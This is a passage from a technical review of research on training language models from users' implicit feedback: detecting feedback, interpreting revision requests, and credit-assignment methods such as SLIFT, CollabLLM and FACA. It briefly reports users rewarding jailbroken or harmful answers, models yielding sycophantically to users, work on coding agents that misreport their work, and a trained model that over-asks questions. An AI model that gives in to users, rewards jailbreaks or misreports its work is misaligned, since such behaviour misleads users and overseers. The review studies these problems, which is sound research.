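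Other failures never appear in the log. The coding-agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues captured had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. They estimate that the average would fall to 58.6 if unlogged, abandoned sessions made up 20 percent of the true total and each scored zero.

### Finding feedback with a language model

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers prompt a language model to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, a description of their five categories and a conversation, and asked it to quote any feedback and name the category. A script then discarded any answer whose quoted words didn't appear in the user's messages.

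They tested this against the 101 pieces of feedback their annotator had found. The model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were correct, was 0.43. Its recall, the share of the annotator's cases that it found, was 0.58. It got both the passage and the category right in only 38 cases, but it never confused praise with a complaint.

Some of the false alarms are debatable. One user said they wanted to know how the model worked, got an explanation, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator labeled it a new question.

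Mixtral needed the categories to find feedback. When the prompt asked only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, and none matched the annotator's. It often quoted the user's original request, which was written before there was a response to react to. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help either, because it gave the top rating to more than 96 percent of its answers.

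Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it label every user message after the first. On short excerpts, precision was 100 percent and recall 69 percent. On the fully labelled conversations, precision fell to 61 percent and recall to 36 percent. On the same conversations, the older prompt had 76 percent precision and 27 percent recall.

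These results are hard to judge because the paper's tables imply very different shares of feedback in the fully labelled conversations. The counts of labelled messages imply that about 83 percent were feedback, in which case a program that flagged every message would have had perfect recall and higher precision than either prompt. The scores from a harder test, in which GPT-4o-mini also had to classify feedback as positive or negative, imply that only about a quarter of the messages were feedback. In that test, 30 percent of the messages it classified as negative were negative, and 26 percent of those it classified as positive were positive.

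People don't always agree on what counts as feedback, which limits how well any detector can score. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On whether a message was feedback, kappa was 0.65 in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues and 0.70 in the one by Liu and colleagues. In the second study, it fell to 0.60 when annotators also had to choose the category of feedback.

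Shaikh and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.71 on their own scheme, but only after discussing their disagreements and labelling again. Many of the early disagreements were about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. GPT-4o-mini did fairly well at the labelling, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.75, but the test had only 108 messages, 21 of which were corrected or reworded requests.

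Newer studies use stronger models. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and reported high accuracy for the positive and negative labels in a sample they checked by hand. Baumann and colleagues compared several models and prompts against human labels and used the best combination. *SWE-WhatIf* also has its detector explain which part of the user's message reacts to which part of the agent's turn, so a person can check the answer. The error rates from 2024 and 2025 therefore aren't a reliable measure of what current detectors can do.

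Even a perfect detector would find many complaints that apply only to the person who made them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Qwen3-30B to find negative feedback in the original categories. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each piece should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9 percent passed, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of a sample of Gemini's labels. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful information, but most people who ask for pasta don't want it vegan.

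Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2024 that even their noisy labels were good enough for training. They used about 8,400 examples with positive feedback to train three small models that had not yet learned to chat. A human judge preferred the trained versions in 69 to 81.5 percent of comparisons with the originals.

Most of this gain seems to come from training on conversations of any kind, though the feedback probably helped somewhat. GPT-4 preferred the largest trained model to the original 78 percent of the time, but it also preferred a version trained on randomly chosen chats to the original 75 percent of the time. Two reward models showed a slightly larger advantage for praised examples over random chats, of 4 and 6 points. Further training that included corrections as negative examples added 1 to 4 points.

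### Which prompts lead to praise and complaints

Users' reactions depend on what they were trying to do as well as on the quality of the response. Liu and colleagues used their detector to collect prompts that led to positive or negative feedback, and compared them with random prompts, using 1,000 of each of the three kinds from both logs. An automatic tool rated the prompts that led to positive feedback as slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with an inappropriate request instead of refusing.

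They also scored the prompts on seven qualities, such as how specific they were and whether they called for problem-solving. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts that led to praise scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.23 for those that led to complaints and 0.31 for random ones. Many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. In these conversations, users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

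In WildChat, by contrast, prompts that led to praise scored highest, at 0.33, though the other two groups were close behind at 0.32 and 0.31. Creative requests account for much of the lead. The low quality of praised prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore have more to do with the hobbyists testing models there than with praise in general. The detector also identifies positive feedback poorly, so many of the 1,000 "praised" prompts in each log may not have led to praise. This doesn't undermine the cases that Liu and colleagues read themselves, in which users clearly rewarded harmful answers.

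Most complaints were about answers the model did give, because refusals were rare. They made up about 2.5 percent of the sampled responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1 percent in WildChat, and were about equally common whether the user complained, praised the response or did neither. But some users do object to a refusal that was right. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to check the negative feedback in their WildChat data for such cases, and found 572.

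## When a request for revision shows that the response failed

Users sometimes object to responses that were right, and they often ask for changes to responses that were good, so a request for revision doesn't always mean that the response failed. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to counting every such request as a failure. Its classifier sorts the messages that follow a response into refinements, which count as attempts to fix a failure, and follow-ups, which count as a sign that the user got what they wanted. Training then makes responses that lead to refinements less likely.

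The argument behind this is short:

1. The user asked for a change to the response.
2. People ask for changes when something is lacking.
3. So the response was lacking.

The first premise depends on reading the user's message correctly. "Now ask him to fix the window too" could be a request to revise the email to the landlord or to write a separate one.

The second premise is too strong. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a language model to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work in 85.7 percent of them. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, which raises the figure, but it is hard to believe that a response failed in that many of them. Anthropic also advises users to treat a first response as a starting point. Anyone who follows this advice will ask for changes to good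 responses as well as bad ones.

The conclusion is ambiguous, because a response can lack something the user now wants without lacking anything it should have had. A request for revision can have four explanations:

- The response broke a stated instruction, as when the tenant wrote "Monday" and the email said "Sunday".
- It missed an unstated wish that the assistant could have guessed. A tenant who wants to "tell my landlord about the heater" presumably wants the email to ask for a repair.
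- The user formed a new wish on seeing the draft.
- The user is mistaken.

A request for revision shows that the response failed only when the assistant didn't follow an instruction or missed a preference it could have guessed from what the user had already written.

### The same words after good and bad responses

A user may say "Make it shorter" for any of these reasons. They may have asked for 100 words and received 300. They may have set no limit but want a short email, as most people would when writing to a landlord. They may have read the draft and decided to send it as a text message, or they may wrongly believe that the landlord's contact form accepts only 500 characters.

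Earlier turns and other users' reactions can reveal a stated limit or a common wish, but the log may contain no evidence of the switch to a text message or the mistake about the form.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a prompt to separate feedback that applies to everyone, roughly half of the total, from purely subjective feedback. The prompt gives "Make it shorter" as an example of subjective feedback. That classification is reasonable for one tenant who set no length limit, but wrong if the tenant had asked for 100 words or if most tenants ask for the same thing.

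A user who asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe is usually revealing a wish they hadn't mentioned, but they might use the same words in other cases. If they had said earlier that they were vegan, the assistant failed to follow a stated instruction. If they had only asked for several other recipes without meat or dairy, the assistant could have guessed that they wanted a vegan one.

In creative work, a user may ask for a second draft to explore alternatives, even if the first was good. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on stylistic controls for writing with language models, describes earlier findings that people have trouble anticipating what a model can produce, and revise their intentions and compare alternatives as they go. A writer may realize they want a colder narrator only after reading a warm one. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examines how WildChat users explore a story by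 editing the same prompt in different directions. Someone who explores this way may well go back to the first version, so their request for another is weak evidence of the first one's quality unless they also say what they disliked.

"Are you sure?" doesn't ask for a change, although many detectors count it as negative feedback. After a correct answer, it may show only that the user is surprised or careful. A question that proposes a different answer is more useful. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11 and a student replied, "isnt it 12.167?" The student was right, as anyone with the scores can check. ChatGPT apologised and agreed, but its agreement is weak evidence that the student was right, since models can learn to give in to users.

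### How much a request should change the estimate

Because the same words can follow good and bad responses, a request for revision is better treated as evidence of a certain strength than as proof. The likelihood ratio measures that strength:

LR = P(request, given that the response failed) / P(request, given that it succeeded)

A request for revision multiplies the odds that the response failed by the ratio of how often people ask for changes after bad responses to how often they ask after good ones. If they ask equally often after both, the ratio is 1 and a request is no evidence of failure, however common requests are.

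As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of responses fail, and users ask for a revision after 60 percent of failures and 15 percent of successes. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and 1,000 responses divide as follows.

| | Request for revision | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response failed | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Response succeeded | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 285 | 715 | 1,000 |

Of the 285 responses that led to a request for revision, 180 (63 percent) had failed, compared with 30 percent of all responses. Among responses that did not lead to a request, 17 percent had failed. A developer who treated every request as a sign of failure would wrongly count 105 good responses as failures and miss 120 bad ones.

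Now suppose the users are drafting partners, who work through several versions with the assistant and also ask for changes after 45 percent of successes. They make 495 requests, of which 180 follow a failure, so a request raises the chance that the response failed only to 36 percent. A developer who estimated a ratio from people asking factual questions and applied it to people writing stories would therefore count many good drafts as failures.

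The ratio also depends on what the user writes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) quotes a user who had rerun a build, tried it with a new checkpoint, and found it "broken still". People rarely write that about a working program, so the ratio for such a message is very high, while the ratio for "Try another version" may be close to 1.

### Users who are mistaken

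When a user and the assistant disagree, the user may be wrong. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied WildChat responses in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A language model labelled whether the user's next message pushed back, meaning that it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant said, or insisted on the user's position. A language model also judged whether the assistant's position was correct. The table gives the shares of users who pushed back, out of those who replied, and the likelihood ratios these shares imply.

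| What the assistant did | Pushback when correct | Pushback when incorrect | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 |

If 30 percent of the assistant's challenges and 30 percent of its endorsements were wrong, pushback would raise the chance of an error only to 35 percent for a challenge and 42 percent for an endorsement. Users also pushed back more often when the assistant correctly challenged them than when it agreed with something false. A developer who treated pushback as failure would therefore reward false agreement over correct challenges.

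These ratios are probably too low. Language models don't always agree about which answers are correct, and mislabelled answers pull the ratio towards 1. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled a sample of the challenges, pushback was 13.8 percent for correct ones and 26.6 percent for incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.9. Huang added the correctness analysis after the main study, and it covers only responses with a clear stance, where users have a position to defend.

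*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the factually correct replies propaganda. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught it making something up. A classifier that detected only negative reactions would treat these two users the same way, although only the second had found an error.

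An LLM judge could check the user's claim, but it can't easily tell the comics expert from someone who is wrong unless it can answer the question correctly itself. If it can, the user's correction adds little.

How much weight a user's correction deserves depends partly on what the user is in a position to know. A tenant knows which day their heater broke and how long they want their email to be, but is less likely to know whether the law makes the landlord pay. A user who reports a test result, such as a failed build, deserves more trust than one who simply disagrees.

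### Repairing an answer and building on it

A user who asks for a refinement wants the last answer again in a better form, while a user who asks a follow-on question accepts the answer and builds on it. A rough test is whether the user still needs the old response once they have the new one. For example, a tenant who replies "Make it shorter" to a long email draft won't need that draft once they have the shorter one, but a tenant who replies "now a text to my neighbour" still needs the email as well as the text.

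*Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the kind of follow-up matters. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify 2,061 follow-up messages to Naver Cue:, a conversational search engine, and trained evaluators rated the response before each one. Ratings were lower when the user then clarified what they had meant, dropped or replaced a condition in their query, or criticised the response. A request for additional information suggested that the response was satisfactory but incomplete.

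The true differences may be larger, because the classifier matched human labels only 71 to 74 percent of the time and Kim and colleagues excluded responses that had failed completely. The ratings came from evaluators, who may not have known what the user wanted.

Many messages fall between a refinement and a follow-on question. If the tenant writes "Translate it into Spanish", they may no longer need the English version, which makes the message look like a refinement. But they may have wanted an English draft first so they could check it, in which case the response succeeded. "Add that I have a baby at home" also asks for a new version, but only because the tenant has supplied a new fact.

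Small differences in wording can decide how a request for revision is labelled. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) sorts students' messages to ChatGPT, and counts "write that in simpler words" as a follow-up or clarification request. A message that begins "i mean" and asks ChatGPT to "just reduce the entire word count by around 300 words" counts as a repair. Without "i mean", that message would be much like "Make it shorter". The phrase suggests a misunderstanding, but people also use it when they have expressed themselves badly, in which case the response may have been a fair reading of what they wrote.

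A simple classifier makes cruder mistakes. *PersonaForge* (2026) looks for corrections by matching a list of expressions that includes "wrong", "error", "try again" and "fix". Such a search would flag "Now ask him to fix the window too" as a correction. It would miss "It broke on Monday, not Sunday", the clearest correction in the landlord conversation, because it contains none of the listed expressions.

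A language model would probably get both of those right. But it would have to guess about the Spanish translation, because the message doesn't show what the tenant had planned. In such cases, a probability would reflect the uncertainty better than a label.

### SLIFT

A single message can also do several things. If the tenant had answered the first email with "It broke on Monday, make it shorter, and write a text to my neighbour", any single label for that message would be partly wrong.

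Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, designed a training method called SLIFT for this problem. A language model first reads the original task, the response and the follow-up message, and splits the message into parts that each make one point. It then labels each part by comparing it with the task:

- **Fix:** every fully valid answer to the task must satisfy this point.
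- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the task, but a valid answer could do without it.
- **Null:** the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, for example because it is vague, conflicts with the task or asks for something separate.

Let V(x) be the set of fully valid answers to task x, and V(x; c) the subset that also satisfies point c. Point c is a Fix if V(x; c) = V(x), and a Spec if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. In the tenant's message, the correct day is a Fix, the shorter length is a Spec, and the text to the neighbour is Null.

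The labelling prompt rules out inferring from a request for revision that the response failed. It says that a user stating a point later is "not evidence that it was required by TASK".

Li and colleagues applied this to 15,000 examples from WildFB, the feedback data that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat. Depending on which model did the labelling, 18 to 19 percent of the parts were Fix, 43 to 44 percent were Spec and 38 percent were Null. So when users asked for a usable change, they usually asked for something a valid answer could have left out. A second language model agreed with 83 to 85 percent of a sample of the labels, which is encouraging, but a check by people would be better.

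A Fix label doesn't necessarily mean that the response failed, because the labelling model isn't shown the response. If an email already includes the day but the user overlooks it and asks for it, the model could still label the request Fix. This does little harm in training, since the email should include the day anyway. A user's false claim about the world is more dangerous, because SLIFT can reject it only if the labelling model identifies it as false.

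### How SLIFT trains on the labels

SLIFT adds two small sets of trainable weights to a model whose original weights stay fixed. One set, the Generalist, learns from the Fix points. The original model reads the task together with the Fix points and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in the logged response. The Generalist learns to give similar probabilities without seeing the Fix points. Its loss, averaged over the response, is:

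KL(G ‖ H) + 0.5 × KL(G ‖ B)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. G is the Generalist's probabilities, H is the original model's with the Fix points, and B is the original model's without them. The second term discourages changes that the Fix points don't call for.

The other set of weights, the Specialist, reads the task and the Generalist's answer. It outputs either KEEP, which leaves the answer unchanged, or APPLY with a short list of changes, which the Generalist then makes in a single revision.

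The Specialist's training examples come from the Spec points, but a point counts only if something in the task or the answer suggests it is relevant. SLIFT uses this rule to try to separate wishes an assistant could have guessed from wishes it couldn't. For example, a wish for a vegan version should lead to KEEP if nothing in the request hinted at it. In one test, a user wanted an email asking their manager for feedback on a dashboard. The first draft covered everything the user asked for, but the Specialist proposed a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan it more easily. An automatic evaluator preferred the revised email.

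### What SLIFT achieved

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on two open models. For MemoryBench, a test of learning from feedback, they trained the models on a simulated user's reactions and then had them answer new requests. For the other two tests in the table, they trained the models on WildFB. IFEval measures how often a model follows every checkable instruction in a prompt. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length. "Whole message" is the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which trains on the follow-up message without splitting it.

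| Model and training | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 49.2 | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, whole message | 49.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SLIFT | 55.9 | 86.4 | 47.7 |
| Ministral3-14B, original | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Ministral3-14B, whole message | 48.7 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Ministral3-14B, SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

SLIFT improved both models on all three tests, while training on the whole message lowered both scores obtained with WildFB data. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, SLIFT made almost no difference. It also helped only slightly on new requests from WildFB. A reward model rated the SLIFT-trained models' answers above the logged ones 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points more often than it did the original models' answers.

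MemoryBench is probably an easier setting than real life. A language model judged the feedback fully usable in 97 percent of MemoryBench's training tasks, compared with 50 percent of WildFB's. Simulated users may also be better than real ones at spotting errors. In Huang's study, the main simulator pushed back on 21 percent of correct challenges and 49 percent of incorrect ones, a much bigger gap than real users showed. MemoryBench used a different simulator, but if it had a similar tendency, complaints in MemoryBench would be more reliable than those in real logs.

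Li and colleagues removed one part of SLIFT at a time, and the results support judging a message against the original task. When the labelling model couldn't see the task, the MemoryBench score fell by 4.8 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Ministral. Giving the whole message one label lowered the scores by 2.9 and 1.9 points.

Training the Generalist on Spec points in the same way as Fix points lowered its scores by 3.6 and 2.2 points. Discarding the Spec points lowered its scores by 4.0 and 1.8 points. On this test, treating optional wishes as requirements was therefore about as bad as ignoring them.

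When the Specialist was trained only on examples that called for a change, Ministral scored 57.6 on IFEval, compared with 65.9 for the original model. Qwen also scored below its original model. A model that learns to revise without learning when to leave an answer alone can break instructions it had already followed.

Some of SLIFT's advantage may come simply from giving the model a second chance to answer. But the Specialist changed fewer than 20 percent of answers in every test, and the Generalist alone beat the original model on all three tests in the table.

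### What thanks proves

A plain "Thanks" gives SLIFT no information, because the user isn't asking for a change. Other methods count thanks as a sign of success, which is sometimes right. The tenant's thanks for the second email is good evidence that it is short enough, because they had just asked for a shorter one and would probably have complained if it were still too long.

The more often tenants notice mistakes, the stronger the evidence a "Thanks" gives that the day is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of such emails give the wrong day. Tenants reply "Thanks" to 20 percent of the emails in which they notice no mistake, and to none in which they notice one. If half of tenants notice a wrong day, an email that gets thanks has an 18 percent chance of giving the wrong day, instead of 30 percent. If only one in ten notices, the chance is 28 percent.

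In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong, and some seemed to agree with it regardless. A trusting user's thanks are therefore especially weak evidence that a response is right about facts the user hasn't checked.

The tenant's later message, "It broke on Monday, not Sunday", should outweigh the earlier thanks when judging whether the email gave the right day. It doesn't cancel the evidence that the email was the right length.

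## Which earlier turn a reaction is about

The complaint about Monday can count against the emails only if someone works out that it is about them. In the log, "It broke on Monday, not Sunday" comes straight after the text to the neighbour, which doesn't mention a day. Researchers use the term credit assignment for deciding which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later result.

Most studies of conversation logs avoid the problem by assuming temporal adjacency, that a user's message reacts to the response just before it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume this when they cut a conversation into triples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues included the assumption in their 2024 definition of feedback and kept it in the guidelines for their 2026 study.

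Liu and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their study, because users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer. It is still a sensible default, since people mostly reply to what they have just read. But annotators who look only for reactions to the last response won't record any others, so we can't tell from their labels how often the assumption is wrong.

### Where adjacency fails

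The landlord conversation shows the simplest failure, in which the user notices a mistake late. If we assign each reaction to the response just before it, the user's complaint counts against the text to the neighbour, even though that text is fine. The only reaction counted for the short email with the wrong day is "Thanks".

A reader who traces the complaint to the emails still has to divide the blame between them. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, which here is the long email. For training, the short email also deserves blame, because it repeats a mistake the model could have fixed.

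Annoyance can also build up over several turns. Suppose the tenant keeps asking for a shorter email, gets drafts of 300, 250 and 200 words, and then writes "Forget it, this is useless". The 200-word draft is the closest to what they wanted, but it gets the harshest reaction. A warm goodbye can be just as misleading about the last response, which matters for systems that collect ratings as users leave.

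A reaction may be about only one part of a long response. If the assistant had added a paragraph on tenants' rights to the first email, "The email's perfect" wouldn't show that the legal advice was right. A method that credits the whole response would still reward the advice, but some methods can assign credit to individual tokens.

One message can also contain both praise and a complaint. Liu and colleagues give the example "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They found more than one category of feedback in only 5 of 443 messages and gave each of these a single label. That count doesn't include messages that react to just one part of a response.

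Sometimes the user is reacting to something outside the conversation. The landlord might phone while the tenant is reading the draft and promise to repair the heater, so the tenant writes "Never mind, I don't need it". A detector could easily misclassify this as a rejection of the draft.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its method computes a reward from the user's next message, partly by looking for words that express sentiment, and reduces the reward if the topic has changed sharply. This would help when a user comes back in a bad mood about something else, but probably not with the complaint about Monday, which is still about the heater.

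Agents add a further difficulty because they can take many steps between two user messages. Suppose the tenant's assistant can search files and send email. It opens an old lease, copies the landlord's email address from it, writes a good email, sends it, and reports that it has finished. The tenant later writes "He never got it". The complaint is about the turn just before it, but the mistake was copying the old address, several steps before that turn ended.

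*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes agents that take dozens or hundreds of steps and fail because of a single early decision. People can label the faulty step, but the labels are expensive and often ambiguous, because finding the step may take expert knowledge.

### Ways to divide the credit

The table lists several alternatives to blaming the last response. It shows where the blame would fall under each one in the landlord conversation if the tenant also rated the whole conversation poorly at the end.

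| Method | What gets the blame | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the last response | The text to the neighbour | Only the log |
| Spread the final rating evenly | Both emails and the text | A rating of the whole conversation |
| Ask a language model to find the target | Probably both emails | A model that can follow the whole conversation |
| Simulate what happens next | Any response that tends to lead to a bad result | A user simulator and many extra conversations |

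Spreading a rating evenly is crude, because good responses in a bad conversation get the same blame as the mistake. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, tried to do better with 1,656 recorded video calls between people. The calls lasted 31 minutes on average, and participants rated afterwards how positive or negative they had felt. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model to score each turn so that the scores add up to the final rating R:

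R ≈ r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x_T, y_T)

One conversation isn't enough to determine these scores, because many different sets of numbers have the same sum. The reward model has to compare conversations and give higher scores to the kinds of turn that are common in well-rated ones. A harmless "Mhm" may then score well only because it is more common in pleasant calls. Lee and colleagues therefore also used the listener's face, raising the scores of turns during which the listener looked pleased.

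*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) instead uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to divide the final rating among one speaker's turns. The model receives the whole transcript and, in one version, written descriptions of the listener's face and voice.

The paper compared the original Llama 2, an open model, with versions trained with each kind of score. Crowdworkers read replies to the same conversations and picked the model they would most like to talk to again. They chose the original model 16 percent of the time and the one trained on the sum alone 2 percent. The model trained with facial expressions got 23 percent. The two that relied on o3-mini got 20 percent without the descriptions of the listener and 21 percent with them.

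So training on poorly divided credit can be worse than not training at all, and a language model can divide the credit about as well as a hand-built method. The evidence is limited because each model had only one training run. On a second set of conversations, the model trained on text-only scores did no better than the original. Small changes to the prompt can also change the scores a lot, according to the paper.

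The text-only version misses reactions that people don't put into words. When one speaker asked "have you finished college?", the text-only version scored the question as neutral or slightly positive. The version with information about the listener scored it as clearly negative, perhaps because the listener looked uncomfortable.

A chat log doesn't show users' facial expressions, but users often say in their follow-up messages what they are reacting to. A capable model that reads the whole landlord conversation would probably connect "Monday, not Sunday" with the emails. Making these connections is harder in long agent sessions, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* cautions that LLM judges are expensive there and can be unreliable.

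### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Another approach is to estimate how a response affects what comes later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from a point in a conversation, have the model write several possible responses, and continue the conversation from each one with a user simulator. A response gets a high reward if the conversations that follow it tend to go well:

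MR(x, y) = E[ R(x, y, future) ]

MR stands for multiturn-aware reward. It resembles the average V(x, y) introduced earlier for the value of a response, but it covers several later turns instead of one follow-up message. The reward for a whole conversation, R, has three parts:

R = task score − min(κ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, for example whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The judge's score is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engaged with the user.

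Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues looked two turns ahead and averaged over three simulated continuations per response. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user, gave it the user's goal, and prompted it to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes.

One example shows why looking ahead matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Response A is complete code, but it also lowercases the text and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Response B asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated A higher, and the task score was zero for both, since A was wrong and B contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for B, because the simulated conversations that followed it produced the right code.

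Wu and colleagues argue that changing a response and running the conversation again measures cause and effect, whereas scoring finished conversations finds only correlations. If polite responses are common in successful conversations, a method that learns from finished conversations may reward politeness even if it makes no difference. Rerunning the conversation avoids this problem, but it measures the effect on a simulated user, and real users may react differently.

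A window of two turns can also end too early. In the landlord conversation, the tenant doesn't complain about the wrong day until three messages after the first email, just outside that email's window. The task score could still reflect the mistake if it comes from comparing the final email with a reference that gives the right day. For an open-ended request with no reference, nothing in the window would reveal the mistake.

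Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses with high and low rewards, then compared it with the same model without this training, prompted to ask questions and take initiative. On average, the trained model performed 18.5 percent better on three tasks, used 13.3 percent fewer tokens and was rated 46.3 percent more interactive by an LLM judge. These are relative gains from low starting points. For example, accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent.

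Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowdworkers write documents with one of the assistants, over at least eight turns. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and people finished 10.4 percent faster than with the original model. This is good evidence that training on simulated futures can help real people, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because the comparison of different reward windows used only simulated users.

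The training also made the model ask more questions than it should. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but it directly answered only 72 percent of clear questions, down from 90 percent. One participant in the user study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

### How FACA uses the next reaction

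*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), a method for training customer-service agents that talk to a user and operate tools such as a bookings database. FACA assumes that a user's reaction is about the agent's turn just before it, but limits how much depends on this assumption by also checking whether the agent completed the task.

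FACA builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how they compare. Each attempt scores 1 if the database ends up in the right state and 0 otherwise. The attempt's outcome advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_outcome = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Ordinary GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the agent wrote during an attempt, so a helpful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake all get equal credit. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome. This happened in 39 percent of groups for the smaller of the two models that Zhao and colleagues trained, and in 31 percent for the larger.

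FACA adds credit for each segment, which is everything the agent does between two user messages, including its tool calls. A language model plays the user and labels what the user is doing in each message. The agent never sees these labels. FACA converts each label into a score f and assigns it to the segment just before the message.

| What the simulated user does | f |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposal, gives a fact the agent asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
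| Replies vaguely, or produces an invalid label | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges a proposal, or changes their mind | −1 |

The scores are rough. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of +1 can reward an unnecessary question, and that users may challenge a correct refusal or change their minds for reasons unrelated to the agent.

FACA then compares reactions across attempts. For each task and segment number, it takes all the attempts that got that far and normalises their scores in the same way as the outcomes:

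A_reaction = (f − mean of f) / standard deviation of f

If only one attempt reached the segment, or all the reactions were the same, A_reaction is zero. The total credit for a segment is

A = A_outcome + λ·A_reaction

with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments, to keep the outcome more important than the reaction.

Suppose the tenant asks an agent to report the broken heater on the landlord's website, and the agent makes four attempts. In attempts 1 and 2, it asks which day the heater broke, and the tenant tells it. In attempt 3, it asks the tenant to "say more" and gets a vague reply. In attempt 4, it proposes a report that says Sunday, and the tenant objects. The reactions are +1, +1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Attempts 1 and 3 eventually succeed. Attempt 2 fails because the agent later enters the wrong flat number, and attempt 4 fails too.

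| Attempt | f | A_reaction | A_outcome | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.51 | −1.00 | −1.75 |

The good question in attempt 2 gets negative credit because the attempt failed, but much less than the bad proposal in attempt 4 does. If all four attempts had failed, A_outcome would be zero and the totals would be 0.45, 0.45, −0.15 and −0.75. The model could still learn that asking for the day worked better than guessing it.

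FACA doesn't pass later reactions back to earlier segments. If the tenant didn't notice the wrong day until three messages later, the reaction would count against the wrong segment. The final check would still lower the credit for the whole attempt, but it couldn't show where the mistake was.

### Results and controls

Zhao and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with FACA and with outcomes only. They kept everything else the same and trained each combination three times. They tested the models on nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family, in which an agent helps simulated customers of airlines, shops, telephone companies and a bank. FACA raised the average success rate from 34.66 to 40.57 percent for the 8B model and from 42.51 to 52.73 percent for the 14B model, and it had the higher success rate in every pair of runs.

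A gain like this could come just from giving different parts of a conversation different credit. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained more 8B models with altered reactions. They moved each reaction by one segment in one model, which breaks adjacency, and made the scores random in another. They also reversed the sign, so that the model learned to provoke bad reactions, and tried a smaller λ.

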